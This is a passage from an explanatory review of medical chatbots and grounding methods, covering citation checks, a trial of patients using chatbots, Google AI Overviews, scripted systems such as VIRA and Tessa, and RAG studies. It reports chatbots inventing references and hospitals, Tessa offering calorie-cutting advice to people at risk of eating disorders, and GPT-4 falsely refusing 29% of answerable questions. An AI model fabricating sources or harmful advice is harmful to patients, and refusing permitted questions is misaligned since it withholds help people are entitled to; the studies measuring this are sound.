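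All these results depend on GPT-4's judgement of whether the pages supported the statements. Three doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources, and GPT-4's judgements matched their majority view 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. GPT-4 still differed from the majority on about one pair in eight, so the true share of unsupported statements could be several percentage points above or below 30%.

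SourceCheckup measures groundedness rather than accuracy, so many of the unsupported statements may well be true. The test is also lenient in that it counted a statement as supported if any page in the list supported it, whereas a reader who clicks the footnote on a sentence sees only one page.

The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered seven models and 800 questions. About 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. These results were almost the same as those for GPT-4 a year earlier.

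Studies of later models have mostly returned to the simpler question of whether the references are real. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that the share of references that were invented ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids inventing references but leaves readers with no sources to check.

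*Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on a postgraduate orthopaedics exam, where it outscored senior trainees on average. A third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, and these appeared in both correct and incorrect answers.

De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, asked four free chatbots for ten journal articles on each of three topics. They made each request three times, in Italian and without logging in, in March 2026. The chatbots supplied 273 of the 360 references requested, and only 190 of those were journal articles. Of these, 128 matched a real article exactly, which is 67% of the articles supplied but 36% of the references requested.

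| Chatbot | Exact matches out of 90 requested |
|---|---|
| Grok | 71 |
| ChatGPT | 46 |
| Perplexity | 11 |
| Meta AI | 0 |

Perplexity's low score is surprising because it is a search service. It lost some matches by listing reports and other non-journal documents, but it also invented references. De Caro and colleagues identify the models behind ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI as GPT-4o, Grok-2 and the Llama 3 series, all old by March 2026. The results reflect what people got from the free chatbots, and the best models of the time might have done much better.

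These three studies show that invented references persisted across several generations of models. None of them repeats SourceCheckup's comparison of every statement with every cited page, so they don't show whether the pages a current model finds by searching support its statements more often than they did for GPT-4o.

### What people achieve with a chatbot

In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether people who consult chatbots get good medical answers and act on them. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Each participant had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they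 liked, such as a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

The conversations help explain the gap. A model working alone received the full scenario, with every relevant symptom in one paragraph. Participants often typed only part of it, as patients do, because they could not tell which details mattered. In most conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but usually alongside others that the participant had to choose between. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, the chatbot told one to lie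 down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The two columns of the table suggest different remedies. People using a chatbot named the condition correctly about 60 percentage points less often than the model did alone, so a chatbot that asked better questions and gave a shorter list of possibilities could recover much of that loss. The models chose the wrong action in more than 40% of cases even when given all the facts, and better conversation alone would not fix that.

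Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models that played patients, but the results did not predict how real people would fare. This is a problem for developers, who rely on simulated conversations because they are cheap.

The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more or less fully. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers found that it may fail to send people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases, and that it did worst at the clinical extremes.

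### Summaries of the open web

Many people now read AI-written health advice without opening a chatbot, because search engines put it above their results. The quality of this advice depends on which pages the software picks to summarize.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* tested Microsoft's Copilot on dietary supplements, a heavily marketed field. The study asked about 30 supplements for six diseases in each of Copilot's three modes, and classified the 3,081 links in the 540 replies. It classed 73% of the links as unverified sources, mostly blogs and other health websites without medical oversight, which made up 61% of all links. The other 27% included supplement manufacturers' websites and Wikipedia, so independent medical sources made up less than 27% of the links.

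Google's AI Overviews are the most prominent example of such summaries. In January 2026 a *Guardian* investigation into their health advice reported that one summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK said this was the opposite of the right advice, because these patients often struggle to get enough calories and need to maintain their weight to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery.

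In another case, a search for the normal range for liver blood tests returned a summary that listed numbers with little context and did not account for age, sex or ethnicity. Normal ranges also differ between laboratories. The British Liver Trust warned that someone with serious liver disease could compare their results with the list, conclude that they were healthy and skip a follow-up appointment.

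Google replied that the great majority of AI Overviews were accurate, that some of the examples came from incomplete screenshots, and that the summaries linked to reputable sources. Its own clinicians reviewed the examples and concluded that in many of them the information was not inaccurate and that high-quality websites supported it. Google still removed the summaries for the liver test searches that the *Guardian* had highlighted. The newspaper found that slight rewordings of the same question continued to produce them.

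Google's defence and the charities' complaint about the liver tests can both be right. A range copied correctly from a good hospital's website is grounded and true for that hospital's laboratory, but it can mislead a patient whose blood was tested at a different one. The original page may include a note about the laboratory or the patient's age, and a summary that omits the note changes what readers conclude from the numbers. An editor preparing a leaflet for patients would be expected to notice this. The advice on pancreatic cancer is a clearer failure because it gave a general rule about healthy eating to people to whom it does not apply.

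The *Guardian* collected striking examples but did not measure how often they occur, so its investigation gives no error rate to compare with Google's claim about the great majority. Even a low error rate would affect many people at Google's scale. If one health summary in 200 were seriously misleading, there would be 5,000 misleading summaries in every million. Removing them search by search is also slow, because people can phrase the same question in many ways.

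## Chatbots limited to text that people have approved

The surest way to stop a chatbot from inventing medical advice is to have it show only text that people have approved. Developers have done this in two main ways. In answer matching, described earlier, the chatbot replies with a stored, human-approved answer. In verbatim quotation, a language model selects a passage in a trusted document, and ordinary software copies that passage onto the screen.

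### Answer matching

In July 2021, Johns Hopkins University and IBM launched VIRA, a chatbot that answered questions about COVID-19 vaccines. *Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (Gretz, Toledo and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. Simple filters first caught abusive messages and greetings, which got stock replies. All other messages went to an intent classifier, a program that matches each message to a concern on a fixed list. "Can I get the jab while nursing?" and "Is it safe for breastfed babies?" should both match the concern "Is breastfeeding safe with the vaccine". The list eventually reached 181 concerns. Medical and public health experts wrote several replies to each one, none longer than 280 characters, and VIRA showed one at random.

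To train the classifier, the team paid people to phrase each concern in their own words, which produced 7,990 examples. The classifier gave its best match a confidence score. If the score was too low, VIRA showed a menu of the three most likely concerns, and the user could choose one or reject them all.

On 2,139 examples held back from training, the classifier had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.77. At those rates, it would match about 88 of every 100 messages to a concern, 77 of them correctly, and send the other 12 to the menu. That is a coverage of 88% and an error rate of about 12% among answers. When it chose the wrong concern, it sent an accurate reply to a different question, such as one about pregnancy to a woman who had asked about breastfeeding.

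VIRA probably did worse with real users, because nearly all the test examples were rewordings of concerns already on its list. The team also checked 200 pairs of a real message and a concern. Half were VIRA's own matches, and the other half were deliberate mismatches chosen at random. VIRA agreed with human judges on 85% of the pairs, so it was wrong on 30. The random mismatches were easy to reject, so most of the 30 errors were probably among VIRA's 100 matches. That would put its precision on real messages nearer 70% than 88%.

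MomConnect, a South African government service for pregnant women and new mothers, uses answer matching on a much larger scale. Its staff write short "content cards" on common questions, health professionals check them, and a tool called Ask-A-Question returns the cards closest to the user's question, unchanged. Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue* reports that the tool had handled more than 880,000 questions by 2025, with 83% accuracy in matching.

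The tool's developer, IDinsight, promised "zero hallucinations and no misleading responses" in *Why "Ask A Question"?*, a post by its chief data scientist (Ravinutala, 2024). The design does prevent hallucinations, as long as the cards are correct, but it can't guarantee that no response will mislead. If the 83% accuracy applied to all 880,000 questions, about 150,000 did not get the right card, and a card on a related topic can easily mislead a worried parent.

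### Quoting a source word for word

Answer matching needs someone to write every answer. Verbatim quotation can use documents that already exist, such as a hospital's guidelines. In 2024 Matt Yeung and colleagues at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a version called "deterministic quoting". It adds a final step to ordinary RAG:

1. Developers give each paragraph-sized passage a unique reference code, which the model receives along with the retrieved text.
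2. The model writes a short commentary and gives the code of each passage it wants to quote.
3. Ordinary software discards any quotation the model has written, looks up the code and inserts the stored passage. If the code doesn't exist, the software rejects the quotation.
4. The reader sees the stored passage in a blue box and the model's commentary on a white background.

The text in the blue box has not passed through the model, so the model cannot have changed it. The model does write the commentary, which can therefore still contain hallucinations. In a preliminary test on 60 questions, Yeung's team found them in 2% of the commentaries, compared with 12% for an ordinary RAG system. The quoted passage was irrelevant 8% of the time, hardly better than the ordinary system's 10%. The test was small and the company has not published the questions, but these results are to be expected, because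 the lookup preserves a passage's wording without affecting which passage is chosen.

A stricter version removes the commentary. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) gave a model a hospital guideline with numbered lines. The model returned only the numbers of the relevant lines, and software then printed those lines. Three clinicians on the team rated the answers to 96 questions about acute care, such as when to involve intensive care in pancreatitis. They judged four answers irrelevant and found no major omissions, but 29% of the answers included material that the doctor didn't need.

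The prompt caused some of this excess by telling the model to include any line it was unsure about. The answers averaged 109 words, compared with 39 for the reference answers. When the team asked for the smallest safe set of sentences instead, the average fell to 45 words, but 17% of the answers had major omissions. The longer answers seem better for a doctor, who can skip an unneeded line but may not notice that one is missing.

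Long documents make this harder. On national guidelines averaging about 5,000 words, GPT-5-mini selected lines totalling 441 words per question, while the reference answers averaged 28. A doctor given an answer that long still has much of the searching to do.

### How a genuine passage can mislead

One of the 96 questions asked for the dose of terlipressin, a drug that doctors use to control bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet. Suppose a hospital's guideline contains this line, with the code BLEED-14: "Suspected variceal bleeding: terlipressin 2 mg intravenously every 4 hours." (The line is invented for this example and is not prescribing advice.)

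A model that writes its own answer could change a dose from 2 mg to 20 mg. With verbatim quotation, the model returns only the label of a line the hospital has approved, such as "BLEED-14", and the software inserts that line, so the doctor sees 2 mg. If the model returns a label that does not exist, such as "BLEED-41", the doctor sees no quotation. This design prevents invented doses, but several other errors remain possible.

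| Error | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Wrong passage | The dose for a kidney complication of liver disease, which doctors also treat with terlipressin |
| Passage out of context | The right dose, without the next line's warning about patients with heart disease |
| Outdated source | Last year's dose, because nobody replaced the line when the hospital changed it |
| Unforeseen question | The adult dose, when the question was about a child |

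Each of these answers would be fully grounded but could still harm the patient. The blue box could increase that risk if doctors take it as a sign that the whole answer is right.

When a chatbot answers by line number, an error of one digit may return the wrong passage. *Clean & Clear*, an earlier study by the same group (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025), includes a sample exchange in which a doctor asks for the definition of a hypertensive emergency, meaning dangerously high blood pressure with organ damage. The sample answer is line 1, but the numbering starts at 0, and line 1 defines hypertensive urgency, the less dangerous condition without organ damage. A doctor who received that line would read genuine guideline text about the wrong condition. The team paraphrased its examples for publication, so the error may be in the paper rather than in the chatbot's answer.

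Designs also differ in how they handle unforeseen questions. VIRA's users could reject every option on the menu. *SafeLLM* instructed its model to first choose one guideline from a list, picking the closest if none fitted. A question about a disease with no guideline would therefore get lines about a different disease, unless the developers added a confidence threshold that let the system decline to answer.

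### Tessa

Tessa, a US chatbot for preventing eating disorders, shows how approved text can fail and what can happen when a company adds generated text. Psychologists wrote it as eight scripted conversations on subjects such as body image, exercise and healthy eating.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial in which 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either used a chatbot or joined a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group, by about 0.2 standard deviations at both three and six months, a small effect. At six months, the odds of having developed an eating disorder were about half as high in the chatbot group. The chatbot made no difference to depression, anxiety or acceptance of thinness as an ideal. The comparison group received no programme, so some of the benefit may have come from receiving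 any kind of help.

The script did not always fit what users typed. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, reviewed up to 52,129 messages from 2,409 people. The chatbot, Tessa, asked users to name things that made them feel good about themselves. One wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and got the reply "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa praised her for remembering a time when she felt confident. The psychologists had approved these replies with more typical answers in mind. They later replaced much of the praise with neutral wording and used software to choose between replies based on the tone of the user's message.

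The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered Tessa to the public, and the company Cass ran it. In 2022 Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could produce replies that nobody had written. The following May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa told Maxwell she could lose one to two pounds a week and suggested eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell, who had an eating disorder for years, sent NEDA screenshots. The charity took Tessa offline less than 24 hours later, on 30 May 2023.

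NEDA and Cass disagree about who was responsible. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told the charity about the change and NEDA would not have approved it. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. They had already been warned in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa had urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said this advice came from the script rather than generative AI, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denied that the team had written it.

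Tessa contained an AI algorithm, but it judged the tone of users' messages and did not write replies. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that the algorithm means Tessa was never truly rule-based, and cites the "great qualities" reply as evidence. This is partly right, and Chan's team also called Tessa a hybrid. But that reply was a scripted line, and tone detection was part of the solution.

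Much of the advice Maxwell received is common in leaflets for people trying to lose weight. If someone had added such a leaflet to Tessa's approved text, Tessa could have given the same harmful advice word for word. Reviewers therefore need to approve text for a particular group of readers. They also need to approve changes to the software. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) later reported a randomised trial of a scripted chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment.

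### Coverage, staff time and stiff dialogue

A chatbot limited to approved text can cover only what its writers had the time and foresight to include. *Democratizing the Development of Chatbots to Improve Public Health* describes a pilot vaccine chatbot that addressed only five concerns, even though its developers started from existing answers by the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They rewrote these answers in a conversational style, and two health professionals checked them.

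VIRA began with 100 concerns and up to four replies for each, so its experts had to keep as many as 400 short texts current. They also had to add new concerns, such as the Omicron variant, which emerged four months after the launch. VIRA could not answer questions about it until someone wrote a reply. Gretz and colleagues tested four automatic methods for finding common concerns in the chat logs. The best found only 45% of those that VIRA's own classifier had identified, so staff could not rely on software alone to spot gaps.

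Reviewing Tessa's conversations took up to 60 hours over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings. That is modest for more than 2,000 users, but it excludes the time spent changing the chatbot. Chan and colleagues recommend regular review even after a chatbot is finished, because fixing one fault can introduce another.

These systems can also save staff time. IDinsight reports that its first version of answer matching for MomConnect cut the helpdesk's workload by 60%. In *Clean & Clear*, doctors took an average of 90 seconds to find the answers to three questions by searching the hospital's guidelines themselves, and 34 seconds with a chatbot that displayed the relevant lines. Only seven doctors took part, and the hospital would have to maintain the guidelines either way.

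Users notice that stored replies are inflexible. Weeks, Sangha and colleagues (2023), in *Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot*, surveyed 58 young adults and health workers about VIRA. Although 78% disagreed that its replies were irrelevant, only half felt it understood them well. Health workers wanted more detail and replies suited to what each person already knew. Tessa could not always explain its own script. It invited users to commit to "no fat talk", but when one asked what that meant, it had no answer and suggested taking a step back.

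### Adding generated conversation

Some newer systems let a model converse freely but use fixed text where a mistake would be most dangerous. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes one for pregnant women and new mothers in India. Software first checks each message for signs of danger, considering the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. A severe headache with changes in vision counts as a crisis during pregnancy, because it can signal dangerously high blood pressure, but calls for same-day care after the birth. Urgent messages get a reply that experts wrote in advance. For routine questions, such as what to eat, GPT-4 Turbo writes an answer from vetted guidelines.

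On 150 test messages, the check caught 86.7% of the emergencies. The rest would have gone to the model, which could still advise urgent care, but in its own words. Expert-written emergency advice therefore helps only if the software recognises the emergency. Lowering the threshold for danger would catch more emergencies but would also send more women to hospital unnecessarily. MomConnect, which passes urgent questions to its staff, reports a similar figure of 85% for detecting urgency.

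Other developers control how a chatbot calculates rather than how it words its answers. *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (Kumar, Seifi et al., 2025) describes a chatbot that talks with doctors in ordinary language but uses tested software for the arithmetic.

| How the doctor wrote the question | Correct results with the calculators | Correct results from a model alone |
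|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 86.4% | 61.8% |
| Medical shorthand | 79.2% | 62.0% |

With full sentences, the chatbot made no arithmetic errors, compared with 16.8% for the model alone. It still got 13.6% of results wrong, so these errors must have come from another step, such as choosing the calculator or reading the patient's details from the question. Kumar and colleagues do not consider it ready for clinical use.

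Verbatim quotation is also still developing. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) applies VerbatimRAG, an open-source system that returns only exact passages, to questions about research papers. Organisations using Ask-A-Question can change one setting to have a model write a summary of the approved cards instead. Ravinutala recommends the summaries only for those who can accept some hallucinations.

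## A cancer service's chatbot compared with versions using Google or no source

RAG can answer questions for which nobody has prepared a reply, but the model still writes the answer and can get it wrong. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, tested how much the source affects those errors. They gave the same language models Japan's Cancer Information Service (CIS), Google results or no source. GPT-4 with the CIS made no recorded errors but answered only about a third of the questions. With no source, it answered every question and hallucinated in 37% of its answers.

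The CIS is the public website of Japan's National Cancer Center, where two of the three authors work. Doctors and other medical professionals develop its pages, which are reviewed before publication.

### Six chatbots and 62 questions

The team combined each of the three options with GPT-4 and with GPT-3.5, making six chatbots. Each answered the same 62 questions once, in Japanese, which gave 372 responses.

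The CIS chatbots used ordinary RAG but searched by keyword as well as by comparing vectors. The keyword formula, BM25, ranks pages by how often they contain the question's words and gives rare words more weight. Keyword search catches exact names, such as drug names, and so complements vectors, which capture meaning. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on UK public health guidance and found that adding keyword search improved it for all eight embedding models they tried.

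The Google chatbots ran a Google search for each question and passed the results, including the ten top-ranked sites, to the model. The other two chatbots answered from their training alone.

The prompt contained an instruction to use the supplied text and the sentence "If you don't know the answer, just say that you don't know". Nishisako and colleagues describe this as the standard instruction for every question, so the chatbots without a source apparently received it too.

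The CIS covered 31 of the 62 questions. The team wrote these by turning the website's content into questions such as "What is…?". The other 31 came from Yahoo! Answers, a Japanese site where members of the public answer one another's questions. The team combined similar posts into single questions and confirmed that the CIS did not cover them.

### Which errors counted

A reviewer sorted the responses into five classes. In one question, someone in Sapporo asked which hospital to choose for a friend with bile duct cancer. The chatbots' replies illustrate four of the classes.

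| Class | Example | Number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| No response | The text has no information about hospitals in that part of Sapporo | 98 |
| No response, but further help | The same, with a suggestion to contact a cancer support centre | 18 |
| Unclear response | Sapporo has hospitals that specialise in this cancer (none named) | 35 |
| Hallucination | A list of hospitals, including one that does not exist | 72 |
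| No issues | All other answers | 149 |

The team defined hallucinations by their risk of medical harm, and included invented names, incorrect facts and claims without evidence. One chatbot wrote that eating a lot of sugar may increase the growth of cancer. The reviewer counted this as a hallucination despite the word "may", because believing it could harm a patient. A statement that exercise can be effective under a doctor's supervision counted only as unclear, because it was unlikely to do much harm.

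A team that counted every unsupported statement would therefore have found more hallucinations.

### Answers and errors for each source

| Source | Model | Questions answered (of 62) | Hallucinations | Share of all questions | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS | GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| CIS | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 3% | 7% |
| Google | GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 13% | 27% |
| Google | GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 23% | 28% |
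| None | GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% | 37% |
| None | GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% | 40% |

Nishisako and colleagues published their results as shares of all questions. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the error rate among answered questions only. By this measure, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were almost equally unreliable with Google. GPT-4's published error rate was much lower than GPT-3.5's because GPT-4 declined 32 of the 62 questions. Excluding those questions doubles its rate from 13% to 27%.

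The team also pooled the two models and reported hallucination rates of 2% for the CIS, 18% for Google and 39% for no source. The table is labelled as covering the 256 questions that received answers, but the percentages are out of all 124 questions put to each pair of chatbots. Counting only answered questions, the rates are 4%, 28% and 39%. The order stays the same, but using Google appears to reduce hallucination much less.

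The paper's odds ratios do not seem to count refusals as error-free answers. The odds of a hallucination are the number of answers with one divided by the number without. After adjusting for other factors, the team found that the odds were 9.4 times as high with Google as with the CIS, and 16.1 times as high with no source. Raw counts that leave out refusals give almost the same ratios, 9.5 and 15.8, whereas counting refusals as error-free would have given much larger ones.

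The instruction to admit ignorance did not work on its own. If the chatbots without a source received it, they failed to follow it all 124 times. The same models often declined to answer when given passages that lacked the answer. A model with no text to consult has nothing to compare the question with, so it tends to guess.

### The cost of refusing

GPT-4 with the CIS declined to answer 9 of the 31 questions that the website covered, a false refusal rate of 29%. GPT-3.5 declined only one, but two of its 30 answers contained hallucinations.

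Faulty retrieval or a badly structured database, the possible causes Nishisako and colleagues suggest, is unlikely to explain most of the false refusals. GPT-3.5 used the same database and answered 28 covered questions without a recorded hallucination, so the search probably found something useful in most cases and GPT-4 treated it as insufficient. GPT-4 also declined more of the covered questions than GPT-3.5 when the chatbots used Google (17 versus three). However, GPT-3.5 may have filled some gaps from its training, as the team did not check whether each answer came from the supplied pages.

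Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. With the CIS, GPT-3.5 gave six more answers without a hallucination than GPT-4 did (28 against 22), but also two more with one. GPT-3.5 is therefore better only if a hallucination does less than three times as much harm as a good answer does good. That may be true for a question about what a biopsy involves, but it probably isn't for one about whether to stop a treatment.

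Using no source is much harder to defend. GPT-4 alone gave 17 more answers without a hallucination than GPT-4 with the CIS, but also 23 more with one. A hospital would have reason to prefer GPT-4 alone only if it believed that the harm from a potentially harmful answer was smaller than the benefit from a good one.

Neither CIS chatbot answered any of the 31 uncovered questions, as intended, and this explains most of the low coverage. The team chose to make half the questions unanswerable from the CIS, so GPT-4's 22 answers out of 62 do not predict how often it would answer real users. If the CIS covered 80% of what people asked, and GPT-4 still answered 71% of those questions, it would answer about 57% of all questions.

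Across all six chatbots, only 18 of the 116 refusals offered any further help, such as a suggestion to contact a support centre. Developers could attach a fixed message with a telephone number to every refusal without increasing the risk of hallucination. The team similarly proposes combining RAG with scripted replies that explain why evidence is lacking or give a warning.

### Weaknesses of the study

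The finding of no errors in 22 answers is compatible with a long-run error rate of up to about 13%. The comparison with Google is also imprecise because the CIS chatbots made only two errors. The team's 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 9.4 is 1.2 to 17.5, and a third error would have reduced the raw ratio from 9.5 to 6.2. For the comparison with chatbots that used no source, the interval is 3.7 to 50.

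The abstract says that two experienced clinicians independently reviewed all the responses. But according to the methods section, one author with eight years of hospital experience classified them and consulted a senior physician about ambiguous cases, and the limitations section also mentions a single reviewer. Without a second full set of ratings, nobody can calculate how closely two clinicians would have agreed, and they could easily disagree about potential harm. The tables add up to 72 hallucinations, but the text reports 76, of which 51 contained clearly false information and 25 made confident claims without evidence.

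The reviewers confirmed that statements were false by checking them against medical guidelines and the CIS. This favours the CIS chatbots, since the website was both their source and part of the standard used to check them. If a page was out of date, the reviewers could have missed the error in a chatbot answer that repeated it.

Answers to the covered questions were also easier to retrieve than answers to patients' questions would be, because the team had written the questions from the pages that contained the answers. A patient might misspell a drug's name or ask several things at once.

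Finally, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were already old when the paper appeared in September 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer errors without a source. The team found no significant difference in hallucinations between the two models, but one declined to answer much more often than the other, so a newer model could produce either more or fewer refusals relative to errors.

### Source quality as a cause of error

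The results look different when covered and uncovered questions are separated, so the large odds ratio for Google may not mean that bad web pages caused the models' errors.

| Source (both models) | Hallucinations among answers, covered questions | Hallucinations among answers, uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| CIS | 2 of 52 (4%) | No answers |
| Google | 5 of 42 (12%) | 17 of 38 (45%) |
| None | 27 of 62 (44%) | 21 of 62 (34%) |

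Google's results helped a great deal on questions that the CIS covers. The gap between Google and the CIS on these questions is small enough to be due to chance, although the CIS chatbots also answered more of them. The web probably has many sound pages on the subjects a national cancer service covers, and CIS pages may have appeared in the search results.

On questions the vetted source didn't cover, the Google chatbots did no better than those without a source, and possibly worse. These questions produced 17 of the Google chatbots' 22 hallucinations. One was which mushroom is most effective against cancer, and both Google chatbots named turkey tail, a fungus sold as a supplement. A search for the best anticancer mushroom will find pages that recommend one, and the model repeats the recommendation. Much of the vetted source's advantage therefore came from having no page on such questions,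 which led the model to decline to answer.

Nishisako and colleagues also blame the quality of the websites, and cite earlier research showing that Japanese cancer websites are more often harmful than reliable. But they did not examine the pages that Google returned. Nor did they specify whether the models received whole pages or only the short extracts in the search results, which would give a model less information.

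Information that doesn't fit the patient can be as much of a problem as false information. In *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google*, physicians rated GPT-4's answers about newly diagnosed gynaecological cancers above the information they found through Google. The most common fault in the Google material was being too general to apply to the patient's type and stage of cancer.

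*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the source better. In March 2025 the team asked three models from the AI search company Perplexity 130 neurology questions. Each model first searched the open web and then only two websites, those of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. The team asked every question four times in each set-up, and two neurologists graded the 3,120 answers without knowing which set-up had produced them.

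| Perplexity model | Correct with the open web | Correct with the two sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

Restricting the search helped the weakest model, Sonar, the most. When Sonar cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or a news site, its odds of a better grade were half as high. In Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, the strongest model, the type of source cited had no significant effect on the grade, perhaps because a more capable model is better at ignoring a poor page. Restricting the search still raised its share of correct answers by eight percentage points. In the two stronger models, the restriction mostly turned partly correct answers into correct ones and hardly changed the share that was plainly wrong.

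Some of this gain may come from the choice of questions. The team wrote them from the Academy's guidelines, so an answer based on European advice that was sound but different could have lost marks. Masanneck and colleagues propose testing this by asking the same questions with the search restricted to European guidelines.

### A database of herbs and supplements

The CIS did not contain an answer to the mushroom question, but a vetted source can cover such subjects if somebody compiles one. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York maintains About Herbs, a database of research on 317 herbs, vitamins and minerals. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026) built a RAG chatbot called AboutHerbsAI from 26 of the database's entries, including turmeric, cannabis and green tea.

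The researchers compared the chatbot with nine general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that were available in April 2025. All ten systems answered five questions about each of the 26 substances, including questions about safety and interactions with cancer drugs. Three reviewers split the 1,300 answers between them and rated them without knowing which system had written each one.

| | AboutHerbsAI | Best general-purpose model |
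|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 of 26 | 16 of 26 |
| Complete | 22 of 26 | 23 of 26 |
| Concise | 26 of 26 | 17 of 26 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus each gave 16 correct answers. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better, so on this subject using a more recent model did not make up for lacking the database. AboutHerbsAI's answers were slightly less complete than those of the best general models, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

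The scores are out of 26, with one mark per substance rather than per answer, which makes the general models look worse than they may be. For example, if a substance counted as correct only when all five answers were right, a model that got 91% of its answers right would score about 16 out of 26.

The general models had no access to the database, and the team did not test a version that used Google, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a vetted source from that of having any source. It also doesn't measure refusals, because every question concerned a substance in the database. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot is limited to what the database contains and may handle vague or everyday wording poorly.

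### Small gains on common questions

A vetted source adds less when a model's training already covers the subject well. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* (Pearson, Reyburn and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o alone with a version that drew on material from two UK charities, Macmillan Cancer Support and The Eve Appeal. Seven specialist nurses rated pairs of answers to eight common questions on six qualities, using a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which version had written each answer.

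| | GPT-4o with charity material | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.98 |
| Sources and references (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 1.80 |
| Total (out of 30) | 24.23 | 21.54 |
| Average length in words | 371 | 309 |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and about four fifths of the difference in the total came from sources and references. These answers were easier for patients to check, but they were longer and scored worse on one of two readability formulas.

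A model judge rated the accuracy of the version with charity material at 4.82, against 4.06 for GPT-4o alone, a clear difference that the nurses had not found. The judge was GPT-4o with the same charity material, so its ratings may have been biased towards answers that resembled its own. A developer who relied on those ratings would have overestimated the benefit of adding the material.

Eight questions are too few to detect an uncommon but dangerous error, and an average rating can hide one. The team also ran the two versions through different interfaces and could not match their settings. The result is still plausible, because the internet has plenty of reliable text on common questions about gynaecological cancer but far less on how astragalus interacts with chemotherapy. As general models improve, a vetted source will probably improve accuracy less, first on common questions, but users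 will still benefit from having pages to check.

### Sorting questions before searching

The CIS chatbots decided whether to answer after reading the retrieved pages. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo instead made a first decision from the question alone. The source was The Heart Hub, a Canadian website that nurses use to educate patients with heart failure.

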